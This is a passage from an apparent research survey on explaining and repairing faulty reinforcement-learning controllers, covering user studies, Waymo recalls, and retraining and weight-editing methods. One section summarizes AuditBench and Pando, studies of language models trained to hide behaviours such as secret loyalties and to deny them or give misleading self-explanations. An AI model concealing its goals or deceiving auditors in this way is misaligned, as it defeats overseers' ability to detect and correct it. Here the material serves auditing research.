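If the collision is nearly certain under both accounts, the ratio of its probabilities under them is about 1, so observing it barely changes the odds between them. Collecting more details from the same few seconds helps only if those details are more likely under one account than the other.

They do disagree about scenes that nobody has run yet.

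| New run in the simulator, without glare | Glare account | Load account | Forklift account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 kg on the forks, forklift ahead | Stops in time | Collision | Collision |
| 900 kg on the forks, stack of pallets ahead | Stops in time | Collision | Stops in time |

Two runs are enough to tell the three accounts apart. If a collision with the pallets has a 95% chance under the load account and a 5% chance under the forklift account, one collision multiplies the odds in favour of the load account over the forklift account by 19.

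The engineers have to write down their predictions before the runs. Otherwise, if a collision happens without glare, a supporter of the glare account can blame a shadow, and the account again fits any outcome. The engineers can also test the account against old recordings that nobody used to devise it. If the same patch of glare lay in front of obstacles on many drives that ended safely, it is a less likely cause.

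### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of post-hoc methods can accept most of this. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other debugging and validation, and Atrey and colleagues themselves recommend saliency maps as an exploratory tool. The Amidar agent is evidence for this use. Few people would have suspected that the agent was using the displayed score, but the saliency maps marked it, and changing the score did harm the agent's play. The maps had suggested a real dependence, although they couldn't show how the agent used the score.

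Anyone who defends explanations this way accepts that they are not evidence of the cause. The evidence comes from the replay or simulated run that follows, so an accident report that stops at a saliency map contains only a guess. If an explanation is a way to find ideas, its defenders must show that it leads investigators to the right one sooner than alternatives such as reading the training records or varying each input in turn.

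The results on unknown cues weaken the defence of attribution maps as a way to form hypotheses, because forming hypotheses means finding cues nobody has thought of yet. In the 2022 tests, the maps were most useful for confirming a cue that the user already suspected. One salient score in one game is a counterexample, but a single case does not show how often the maps will reveal an unsuspected cue.

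### A procedure for accepting an explanation

1. **State the account so that a run could refute it.** Name the feature, the controller's response to it and the resulting behaviour: "above 600 kg, the policy brakes at the same distance whatever the load."
2. **Scramble the weights and recompute the explanation.** Use a cluttered scene. If the explanation hardly changes, discard the method.
3. **Plant a similar fault in a copy of the controller.** The method should find it there and should not report it in a healthy copy.
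4. **Change the feature in a replay or simulator.** The malfunction should disappear or shrink. Change an unmarked feature as well, for comparison.
5. **Predict new cases in writing, then run them.** Include cases where a rival account predicts something else. Someone tossing a coin would get five yes-or-no predictions right only once in 32 attempts.

Scrambling and planting test the explanation method, so engineers can run them before any accident and keep the results. Changing the feature and predicting new cases test a particular explanation, and they work equally well if the idea came from a training log or a colleague's hunch. An explanation that passes these two tests can guide a repair even if the method that suggested it is poor. If nobody can rerun the controller, the investigator should record the explanation as a hypothesis and choose a repair that would work even if the explanation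 is wrong, such as a lower load limit or a monitor that computes the stopping distance.

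## Whether explanations help people and programs find the fault

An explanation can pass all of these tests and still not help the reader, who may misread it or might have found the fault just as quickly without it. Its usefulness also depends heavily on the reader's role. An operator, like the one in the Uber at Tempe, has seconds to decide whether to take over. An investigator has weeks to study the recordings but often can't change the software. An engineer has the code and can retrain the controller, try a repair and run it again. Several experiments have tested explanations on people, though most participants were students or members of the public.

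### A flaw that the videos didn't reveal

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest result in favour of explanations. The researchers trained two agents to play Space Invaders, a game in which a ship shoots at descending aliens, and the two had almost the same average score. For one agent, they masked its ship on the screen, so it had no information about the ship's position. They had tried cruder flaws, but people could easily spot them. With half the screen hidden, the agent played only in the visible half, and with the bullets hidden, it sheltered under the barriers for most of the game.

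Sixty people who weren't experts in machine learning played the game for five minutes and watched one video of each agent. They said which agent had a malfunction, and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. They then studied 20 explanations, ten for each agent. Each explanation paired a moment from the game with a counterfactual image and highlighted the changes. A neural network generated these images for half the participants. For the rest, a program searched 25 million real frames for the closest one in which the agent had chosen another action. Finally, participants saw a tally of the objects they thought each agent had paid attention to, and answered the original questions again.

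| Counterfactual images | Identified the flawed agent before | Identified it after |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by a network | 17 of 30 (57%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Closest real frames | 19 of 30 (63%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

With the generated images, 60% of the group also named the exact flaw, which none of them had done with the videos. The flawed agent's ship never moved in any of its generated images, which strongly suggested that the ship's position made no difference to the agent. The real frames often differed from the original moment in many ways at once. In a separate test, people rated the generated images as less realistic than frames from the game (4.0 against 5.0 out of 6), but the generated images were evidently more useful.

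The same people answered before and after, so practice alone might have improved their answers. This is unlikely, because the group with real frames went through the same steps and didn't improve. Its decline was small enough to be chance. All 60 participants said the explanations were useful, including those who did no better with them.

A single video is a weak baseline, because an investigator who can replay the game could hide each of the four kinds of object in turn and rerun both agents. Hiding the ship would leave the flawed agent's commands unchanged and probably alter the normal agent's. The researchers also generated the flawed agent's images with a different setting to make the changes easier to see. Neither agent had malfunctioned, since both cleared all the aliens in their videos. The study therefore resembled a check before deployment, when there is no recorded failure to start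 from.

### Searching recordings for a trigger

In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) planted a fault that was visible in the agent's behaviour. A simulated car drove normally on a four-lane highway until it was in the second lane, directly above another car on the screen. Then a second policy took over and tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning had to find what triggered the switch.

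Eight of the students used ASQ-IT, a tool that searches recorded drives. The user chooses from menus how a clip should start and end, such as from lane 1 to lane 4, and what should change or stay the same in between. The program turns the request into a temporal-logic formula and displays up to four matching clips at a time. The other five students could watch 40 clips that HIGHLIGHTS had selected, in order of importance. All 13 students first watched two videos of the fault and proposed possible triggers, then used their tool to check those proposals.

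| Tool | Exact trigger among the first hypotheses | Exact trigger as the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The HIGHLIGHTS group did better at first but worse by the end. Three of its members rejected the exact trigger in favour of a broader one that was only partly right. They couldn't ask for clips that would have tested their idea, such as one showing the car above another car in a different lane. With so few participants, chance could explain either difference. The first author also sat with each student and encouraged them to think aloud, which may have made them more careful than if they had worked alone.

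ASQ-IT, which Amitai and colleagues describe as an explanation system, treats the policy as a black box and searches recordings of what the car did. HIGHLIGHTS, which uses the controller's value estimates, led fewer people to the right answer. The result therefore supports searchable logs at least as much as explanations. An engineer at the warehouse could use a similar search to find every approach to an obstacle with more than 600 kg on the forks, and would see the vehicle braking too late.

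### Guessing what an agent is trying to do

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with four agents trained to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. Their goals were to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, and to lose a life as fast as possible. A hundred people recruited online saw explanations of the agents' decisions and chose the goal they thought each agent was pursuing. They answered four questions for each of four explanation methods, and guessing would have given 25% correct answers on average.

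| What the explanation contained | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar moment from its training | 53.0% |
| The rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| A saliency map for the next action | 22.5% |

The most useful explanation was again a recording of behaviour. When people used the saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for every goal. They expected certain parts of the screen to matter for each goal, but the networks apparently relied on other parts.

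Of the four agents, the one that tried to lose a life is most like a malfunctioning controller, since a designer who put the wrong sign on a survival reward would produce a similar agent. Participants who saw the agents' expected rewards recognised it about half the time, because it was the only agent with negative ones. The same explanation left them little better than chance at identifying the other three goals. An explanation that works poorly on average can therefore still be the right one for a particular fault.

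Participants were poor judges of what they had understood. They rated the sentence about the next action almost as highly as the video for helping them understand the goal (3.50 and 3.56 out of 5). But when they were very confident in an answer based on the sentence, they were right only 21% of the time, compared with 60% for the video. Asking staff which explanation tool they understood could therefore easily lead a company to choose the wrong one.

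Towers and colleagues had no group without explanations, so their study can rank the methods but can't show how much any of them helped. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) included a control group and tested how well 124 non-experts understood an agent in a simple strategy game. Only participants who saw both saliency maps and reward-decomposition bars did better than the control group by a statistically significant margin. The test measured general understanding, and participants had no fault to find.

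### Readable models and overlooked mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found that being able to read a model sometimes made it harder for people to notice its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that was a weighted sum of either two or eight features. All participants saw the same apartments, but some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions.

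The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though those who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at predicting its output.

The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd apartment. In one follow-up, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In another, the researchers added a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. This suggests that a monitor that flags unfamiliar situations would help an operator more than a display of the controller's reasoning. An investigator could follow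 the first experiment and write down her own account of the accident before she reads the explanation. But pricing an apartment involves no moving machine and no deadline, so the effect might be different in a vehicle.

Engineers often assume that people can check safety rules written as logical formulas. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers that claimed people could interpret such formulas, none of which had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors. They then tested 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods. Participants read temporal-logic rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. For each rule, they had to decide whether every plan that obeyed it would win, whether no plan could obey it, or whether a plan could obey it and still lose.

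On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", and they were usually wrong about rules that allowed the team to lose. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods scored higher on average, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

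The follow-up *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether active learning, a teaching technique, improved people's checking. Accuracy averaged 65% and did not differ significantly between people who used active learning, with or without feedback, and people who didn't.

These tasks are harder than most of what an investigator does with a formula. She usually has one recorded run and wants to know whether it broke the rule, which a program can check. The difficulty is more likely to affect an engineer who writes a new rule for a monitor after an accident. She has to imagine runs that would obey the rule and still end badly, the cases that participants overlooked. Siu and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about how well people validate real robots.

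### Operators, investigators and engineers

| Study | Closest user | Main difference from that user's work |
|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Operator | No time pressure, and the model only gave advice |
| Amitai and colleagues | Investigator | One planted trigger, and about 45 minutes instead of weeks |
| Olson and colleagues | Investigator | No recorded failure, and a choice of four possible flaws |
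| Towers and colleagues | Investigator | A goal to name instead of a fault to find |
| Siu and colleagues | Engineer | No way to run the rules and see what happened |

None of these studies tested working operators on real incidents, and none let participants edit a controller's code. Experienced people investigated real incidents at Cruise and Hugging Face, but no second team worked on the same incident without the explanations or transcripts. To test whether explanations add anything to the usual tools, researchers would have to give two groups the same logs, replay and simulator, and give only one of them the explanations.

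### Programs as investigators

Researchers can run that kind of comparison more cheaply if a program does the investigating. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret geopolitical loyalties or excessive deference to the user, and trained them not to confess when asked directly. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools.

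The agent did best with tools that used other language models to write a wide variety of prompts for the suspect model. A tool that does well on its own can still fail to help, because the agent has to run it at the right time, recognise the clue and follow it up. Models that had learned their hidden behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to investigate than those that had learned it from demonstrations.

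*Pando* (Zhong et al., 2026) tested whether examining a model's internals helps an investigator predict its behaviour better than questioning it does. Some of the models explained themselves truthfully, some gave no explanation and some gave a misleading one. Each method that used the model's internals was compared with a method that had only the same record of questions and answers. When the models explained themselves truthfully, questioning alone did at least as well as every internal method. Gradient-based attribution is the most likely of the few internal methods that might do better, and Zhong and colleagues single it out for models that give no explanation or a false one.

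The warehouse vehicle can't describe its reasons, so it resembles the models that gave no explanation. But technicians can still run it on chosen scenes and record when it brakes. For a controller, ordinary testing in a simulator takes the place of simple questioning, and an explanation method has to do better than an equal number of those tests.

More records don't always help either. Rachum and colleagues cite research on programs that repair code, in which adding full execution traces helped in only two of six combinations of dataset and model. They also cite ALMANACS, a benchmark in which a language model had to predict another model's behaviour. None of the explanation methods tested led to better predictions than giving no explanation.

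### Scoring an explanation by the repair

Rachum and colleagues designed EvalXRL to run a comparison of this kind on controllers trained by reinforcement learning. A language-model coding agent gets a deliberately broken controller, its code and weights, and the means to retrain it. It also gets one explanation method, such as reward decomposition or a decision tree copied from the policy. The agent can use the method as often as its budget allows, changing the settings to test new ideas, and then submits a repaired controller. A separate program scores the repair in an environment the agent can't alter.

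Some of the planted faults are training mistakes. One controller, for example, discounts future rewards so steeply that it collects small treasures nearby instead of larger ones farther away. Other faults are boundary violations with no error in the code, such as a cooling controller trained on summer weather and deployed in winter, or a traffic-light controller trained on quiet periods and deployed at rush hour.

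The repair score is

(repaired − broken) / (clean − broken),

where each term is a controller's performance on the task and "clean" refers to a version without the fault. A score of 0 means that the repair achieved nothing, and 1 means that it restored the original performance.

Two controls provide reference points for the score. In one, the coding agent has no explanation method and must work from the code, the weights and its own experiments. In the other, it receives a plain description of the fault. Suppose the warehouse vehicle averages 90 points per simulated shift when trained on all approved loads, and 50 when trained only on loads up to 600 kg. The results might look like this.

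| What the coding agent receives | Points after repair | Repair score | Difference from no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 74 | (74 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.60 | – |
| Shapley values | 70 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Counterfactual states | 82 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| A description of the fault | 86 | 0.90 | +0.30 |

The agent scored 0.80 with the counterfactual states and would have scored 0.60 without them. That gain of 0.20 is two-thirds of what the agent gained from being told the answer. Even with the answer, it didn't fully restore the vehicle, because carrying out a repair can be harder than diagnosing the fault.

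In this example, the Shapley values made the repair worse. Rachum and colleagues predict that this will happen for at least one combination of method and fault, most likely when a method correctly identifies a symptom that isn't the cause and the agent works on that symptom. The main score is limited to the range 0 to 1, so they will also report the unrestricted value, which can show that a repair left the controller worse than before. They plan at least six runs of each combination because reinforcement learning results vary a lot between runs.

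The agent never has to say what was wrong. It could retrain the warehouse vehicle on a wider range of loads as a routine precaution and get a high score without discovering that weight mattered. EvalXRL would therefore be a more direct test of whether explanations lead to better repairs than of whether they help locate the cause. Rachum and colleagues considered grading the diagnosis as well, but expected this to be too subjective for a main measure.

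The faults are hand-made, and the coding agent may recognise some of them from its training data. It also reads text and numbers differently from the way a person reads a chart, so the researchers suggest a pilot comparing its verdicts with those of about 12 people experienced in software engineering. They call this the "immediate next step". Until someone does it, they regard the benchmark as a filter and not a substitute for studies of people.

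## Choosing a repair and retraining the controller

An engineer who knows why a controller malfunctioned still has to decide what to change. She can narrow the operating envelope, add a rule that overrides the controller, correct a sensor or an estimate, retrain the policy on new data, or edit the network's weights. These repairs differ in how accurate the explanation of the malfunction must be, from those that work even when it is mostly wrong to those that achieve nothing unless it is right in detail.

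### Matching the repair to the cause

| Repair | Rough speed | Likely side effects | What the explanation has to get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the operating envelope | Often the same day | Lost or slower service | The conditions in which the failures happen |
| Add a rule or constraint | Days to weeks | Needless stops, or conflicts with the controller's other actions | The hazard, and a way to measure it |
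| Correct a sensor or estimator | Minutes for a calibration, weeks for a perception network | Later modules may have adapted to the old errors | Which signal was wrong, and that correcting it prevents the failure |
| Retrain on new data | Days to months | Any behaviour can change | Which situations the training lacked or taught wrongly |
| Edit the network | Minutes to hours of computing, once engineers know what to edit | Changes wherever the same weights are in use | The outputs required, or the internal part responsible |

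In the warehouse, the owner could lower the approved load to 600 kg within minutes. This would prevent the collision even if he wrongly believed that heavy pallets block the scanner, because he would still be right that the failure occurs with heavy loads. A monitor that computes the stopping distance needs the load, the speed and the brakes' rated force, but no explanation of the network's behavior. Retraining on simulated loads of up to 1,000 kg will help only if the controller failed because its training data lacked such loads.

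Narrowing can still fail if the owner picks the wrong limit. Suppose he keeps the 1,000 kg loads but caps the speed at 1.8 metres per second. The vehicle would then need about 2.3 metres to stop, the same distance at which it began braking before the accident. But the policy had learned to leave a 30-centimetre margin with a 600 kg load, so at the lower speed it would probably start braking about 1.9 metres from the forklift and hit it again.

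Leveson's description of a process model helps match the repair to the fault. If the model's current values are wrong, the repair belongs in the sensor or estimator. In the cooling system whose sensor reads 5°C too high, retraining the policy on the faulty readings would teach it to compensate for the extra 5 degrees. It would then cool too little once a technician replaced the sensor.

If the reward is wrong, new training situations won't help. In one fault that Rachum and colleagues plan to plant, the training program clips the rewards, so a large treasure earns the same reward as a small one. An agent could practise on any number of new maps without learning to prefer the large treasure.

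### Flooded roads

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, responded to a flood in April 2026 by first narrowing its operating envelope. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, an empty car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reported that floodwater in San Antonio swept the car away.

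The car had detected the hazard, and the fault lay in how the system responded, so better flood detection would not have been the obvious repair. Before correcting this, Waymo changed the approved scope of operation on the same day to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather controls and map changes. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo could apply this interim remedy without knowing the cause of the fault, and the report's field for the cause is blank.

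The remedy changed the company's own picture of where the controller could work, but left the controller's process model as it was. The new boundary also depended on weather and location, which are only indirect signs of water on the road, so it can exclude a dry road during a storm and still admit a road flooded by a burst pipe on a clear day. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The restrictions of 20 April apparently hadn't covered all of those streets.

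A rule that stopped the car at any water would sometimes make it block traffic needlessly. FOX 7 Austin also described a Waymo that blocked traffic in early May, apparently because of water on the road that human drivers in the next lane crossed without trouble.

NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, lists the remedy as still under development and requires Waymo to describe it in an amended report. Neither document contains a final remedy.

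### Closed freeway lanes

In the recall for freeway construction zones, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive, repaired the software, and then restricted driving again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures that included better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The next day, Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it could identify and address the root causes.

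The report gives two causes, joined by "and/or". The software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Failed recognition is a fault in the system's estimate of its surroundings. Wrong priority is a fault in the trade-off that follows, and better recognition would not correct it. (Waymo had already changed a priority in 2025, in its repair for passing school buses, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*.)

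The update that Waymo began installing on 16 June addressed both causes. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. This repair is useful when the diagnosis is uncertain, because it can reduce the harm whichever cause brought the car there. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help. It began to reopen freeways on 25 June, about five weeks after the second restriction. Until then, cars avoided highways, which could make rides longer, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

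The incursions resumed in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo later stopped freeway service across the United States. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, reports that Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November, while the software remedy was still in development. Nobody reported a collision or an injury from these events.

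The incidents returned, so the June repair was incomplete, but their return doesn't show which part of it failed. Waymo may have identified the two causes correctly and made too weak an update, or the cars may have entered the lanes for a reason it had not identified. The recall documents don't describe the evidence for either cause. The incident counts also don't show whether incidents became rarer, because they aren't adjusted for how far the cars drove on freeways. In each round, narrowing depended less on the diagnosis than the rest of the repair did, but it protected road workers only while it lasted.

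### Choosing new training images from groups of failures

The simplest kind of retraining uses no explanation. Engineers add the recorded failures and the correct commands to the training data and continue training. But a single collision provides only a few seconds of data, and a large network can learn to brake for one forklift in one aisle without learning anything about weight. Engineers therefore need more examples of the same fault.

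HUDD, a method for networks that analyse images, uses heatmaps to find them. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*.

1. For each test image that the network got wrong, the program computes a heatmap of how much each internal unit contributed to the output.
2. It measures the distance between every pair of heatmaps and groups the closest ones. Images in the same group should have failed for the same reason.
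3. An engineer looks for what the images in each group share. In a network that works out where a driver is looking, this might be eyes that are almost shut.
4. The program computes heatmaps for a large pool of new, unlabelled images and selects those closest to each group.
5. People label only the selected images, and the engineers retrain the network with them.

The retraining doesn't depend on the engineer's interpretation, because the program selects images by distance. If she attributes a group's failures to poor lighting when the real cause was half-closed eyes, her safety report will be wrong, but the program may still select the right new training images.

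Fahmy and colleagues found that, on networks for cars, HUDD identified all the distinct causes of error and improved accuracy more than existing ways of choosing images. SAFE, a later method from much of the same team, weakens the case for the heatmaps. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues presented it in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction and Clustering* (2022). SAFE groups the failed images by appearance, using features from a separate network trained on ordinary photographs, and needs no access to the faulty network. The researchers report that it identified the different causes better and needed less time and memory. Most of the benefit may therefore come from grouping the failures, which engineers can do without explaining any decision.

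Both methods correct the perception part of the process model, which links an image to what it shows. Neither would have found the warehouse fault, because the images of the aisle were ordinary.

### Tracing a robot's failures to its demonstrations

Many robots learn by imitating demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through a task. Some demonstrations teach bad habits. *CUPID: Curating Data your Robot Loves with Influence Functions* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating how much each demonstration helps or harms the trained robot's performance.

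The program starts with recorded runs of the robot. For each action in a run, it estimates how much more or less likely that action would become if one demonstration counted slightly more in training. It can calculate this from the gradients of the policy and of the training error, without retraining. The score of a demonstration ξ is roughly

Ψ(ξ) = average over runs of [R × total influence of ξ on the actions in the run],

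where R is +1 for a successful run and −1 for a failed one. A demonstration gets a low score if it mainly encourages the actions found in failed runs.

Suppose a robot succeeds in six runs and fails in four. Demonstration A has an influence of 0.1 on each successful run and 0.4 on each failed one, so its score is (6 × 0.1 − 4 × 0.4) / 10 = −0.10. Demonstration B has an influence of 0.3 on each successful run and 0.1 on each failed one, so its score is +0.14. The engineers would remove A and retrain the controller.

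Unlike a saliency map, this explanation traces the controller's behaviour to its training data. Engineers can change the process model by removing demonstration A and retraining, without knowing what was wrong with the demonstration. Agia and colleagues report that policies trained on less than a third of the data, chosen using CUPID's scores, could match the best results on a standard set of simulated robot tasks. They also used the scores to choose which newly collected demonstrations to add. These experiments compare ways of choosing data, so they are good evidence that the scores contain useful information, but they don't show that CUPID repairs a particular malfunction better than a few new demonstrations of the failed case would.

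The scores also depend on which runs the engineers record. If no recorded run includes a heavy object, demonstrations with heavy objects will have little measured influence, and an engineer who keeps only the top third could delete them. The robot would then do better on average, but its training data would cover fewer situations.

### Restarting training at the critical moments

RICE uses a version of StateMask, the method that finds critical steps by randomising actions, to continue training a policy that has stopped improving. A policy that usually fails late in a task gets most of its training on the easy early part, so RICE resets the simulator to the critical steps and trains the policy from there.

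1. The program runs the policy and uses the mask to find the critical states.
2. At the start of each new training run, it resets the simulator to one of these states with probability p, and to an ordinary starting point with probability 1 − p.
3. It adds a bonus to the reward for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the policy tries alternatives to its old actions.
4. It updates the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning and repeats.

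If p is 0.25, a quarter of the training episodes start at critical moments. The rest start at ordinary ones, so that the policy doesn't specialise in critical moments and get worse elsewhere.

RICE tests its retraining method on simulated robots and on applications such as driving and network defence. The method generally gained more reward than continued training without explanations. Restarting from states that the mask selected also worked better than restarting from randomly picked states, so the gain didn't come only from practising in the middle of a run. Among the studies of retraining covered here, this comparison comes closest to directly testing what the explanation added. But RICE started with a policy stuck at mediocre performance rather than one that had malfunctioned in service.

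RICE corrects what the policy has learned about the consequences of its actions, but only as well as the simulator models them. For the warehouse vehicle, RICE might restart training two metres before every crossing. If the simulator still contained no load over 600 kg, the vehicle would practise braking thousands of times and still brake too late with a 900 kg load.

### Penalising reliance on a forbidden input

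Sometimes an investigator knows that a policy depends on something it should ignore. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty for this to the training objective of a classifier:

loss = prediction error + λ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log p_nk)² + a small penalty on large weights.

Here x_nd is input d of example n, and p_nk is the probability that the model gives to answer k. A person sets A_nd to 1 where an input should not matter and to 0 elsewhere. The derivative measures how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, so the penalty makes the model insensitive to the inputs marked 1. A larger λ makes the penalty stronger.

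A simple example is based on the Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Suppose a model predicts the ball's height from two inputs, the ball's height b and the opponent's paddle height q, and that b = q throughout training. The model outputs w₁b + w₂q, so any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. If both weights are 0.5 and the opponent disappears, so that q = 0, the model's estimate halves. The penalty on q adds λw₂² to the loss, which makes w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 the best solution. Both models fit the training data equally well, so retraining on more of the same data without the penalty would not have corrected the fault.

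Here the explanation has to identify the right input. If the technicians forbid the patch of glare when weight was the cause, they gain nothing, and forbidding a useful input can do harm, as removing properties did in the boxing game. The penalty also controls only small changes near the training examples. A network can ignore a slight brightening of the glare and still respond when the glare covers half the image. Engineers can often avoid the penalty formula and its limits by randomly varying the forbidden input in the training data.

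A successful repair can be poor evidence for the explanation that led to it. Researchers had trained models that answer questions about pictures to use the image regions that people considered relevant, and the models improved. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, used random, irrelevant regions instead and got similar improvements. They concluded that the extra training had mainly stopped the models from overfitting to common answers.

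### Adding rules without retraining

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) describes LEGIBLE, which corrects some of the network's decisions as it makes them, without changing the network itself. It first runs the policy and extracts rules about which actions the policy takes or avoids in which situations. Engineers then supply metamorphic relations, which are general facts about how the action should change in the task when the observation changes. On a highway, for example, mirroring the situation from left to right should mirror the action.

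The program uses these relations to extend the rules to new situations. It then makes the policy follow each extended rule in the simulator and keeps the ones that raise the reward. If a rule helps, the policy had learned something for one case but not for the other, so the rule both describes the weakness and repairs it.

Rachum and colleagues found weaknesses this way in 11 environments. They report that the largest gain was 273% more total reward, on a simulated highway. They note that they studied only one method, so they can't compare it with others. An engineer who knew about the symmetry could have added mirrored scenes to the training data without extracting any rules.

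The relation has to be exact enough to expose the fault. In the warehouse, an engineer might propose that a heavier load should never make the vehicle brake later. The policy already satisfies this relation, because it brakes at the same distance with 600 and 900 kg. Only a relation that specifies how much earlier to brake would expose the fault, and anyone who can write that relation could put it directly into a monitor. Either way, the network's process model stays wrong, and the missing relation is in a separate rule.

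### Editing a network with a guarantee

Provable repair changes a network's weights so that its output is certain to meet a stated requirement. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, make this possible by keeping two copies of the weights. In many networks each unit is either on or off for a given input, and a change to the weights can switch units in ways that are hard to predict. In their design, one copy decides which units are on and the other computes the values. The engineers edit a single layer of the second copy. The on-off pattern stays fixed, so the output changes in direct proportion to the edit, and a standard optimisation program can find

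the smallest change Δ such that the edited network meets the requirement at every listed input.

If no change to that layer would work, the program can establish that too.

In a simplified example, a warehouse vehicle's network outputs the distance at which to brake. Its last layer computes 2.0h₁ + 0.6h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of two internal units. With 900 kg on the forks, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.5, so the vehicle brakes at 2.3 metres. The engineers require at least 2.8 metres. The smallest edit needed to meet this requirement, measured by the total change in the weights, raises the first weight from 2.0 to 2.5.

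This guarantees the recorded case but also affects others. With an empty vehicle, h₁ = 0.8 and h₂ = 0, so the braking distance rises from 1.6 metres to 2.0, although the vehicle needs only 0.8 metres to stop. With 1,000 kg, the internal units probably have the same values as with 900, since the policy did not distinguish between loads above 600 kg. The vehicle would brake at 2.8 metres and need the full distance to stop, leaving no margin. If the units feeding the last layer have the same values for both loads, no edit to that layer could make the policy treat them differently.

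Sotoudeh and Thakur can also guarantee the output over a whole region of inputs, such as every load from 600 to 1,000 kg, if the network consists of straight-line pieces. They demonstrated this on two-dimensional slices of the inputs to an aircraft collision-avoidance network. A region covering all possible camera images of a forklift would be far harder to specify, and harder still to compute. Fu and Li's REASSURE, presented in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2022), limits the side effects by adding a small patch network that acts mainly near the faulty input.

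An engineer using provable repair doesn't need to know why the network failed, but she has to specify the correct output. The guarantee applies to individual decisions, but a vehicle that brakes earlier will receive different inputs afterwards.

### Losing behaviour that was sound

Retraining can damage abilities the controller already had. A network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so training on heavy loads also changes the weights that determine its behaviour with light ones. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. If the warehouse's engineers retrained only on loads over 600 kg, the vehicle might start to brake at 3 metres with empty forks, or no longer be able to steer around a pillar that never appeared in the new runs.

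The usual protection is to mix old training data with the new. When the old data is unavailable, engineers can penalise changes to the weights that mattered most. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, minimise

error on the new task + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is the old value of weight i and Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old behaviour depended on it.

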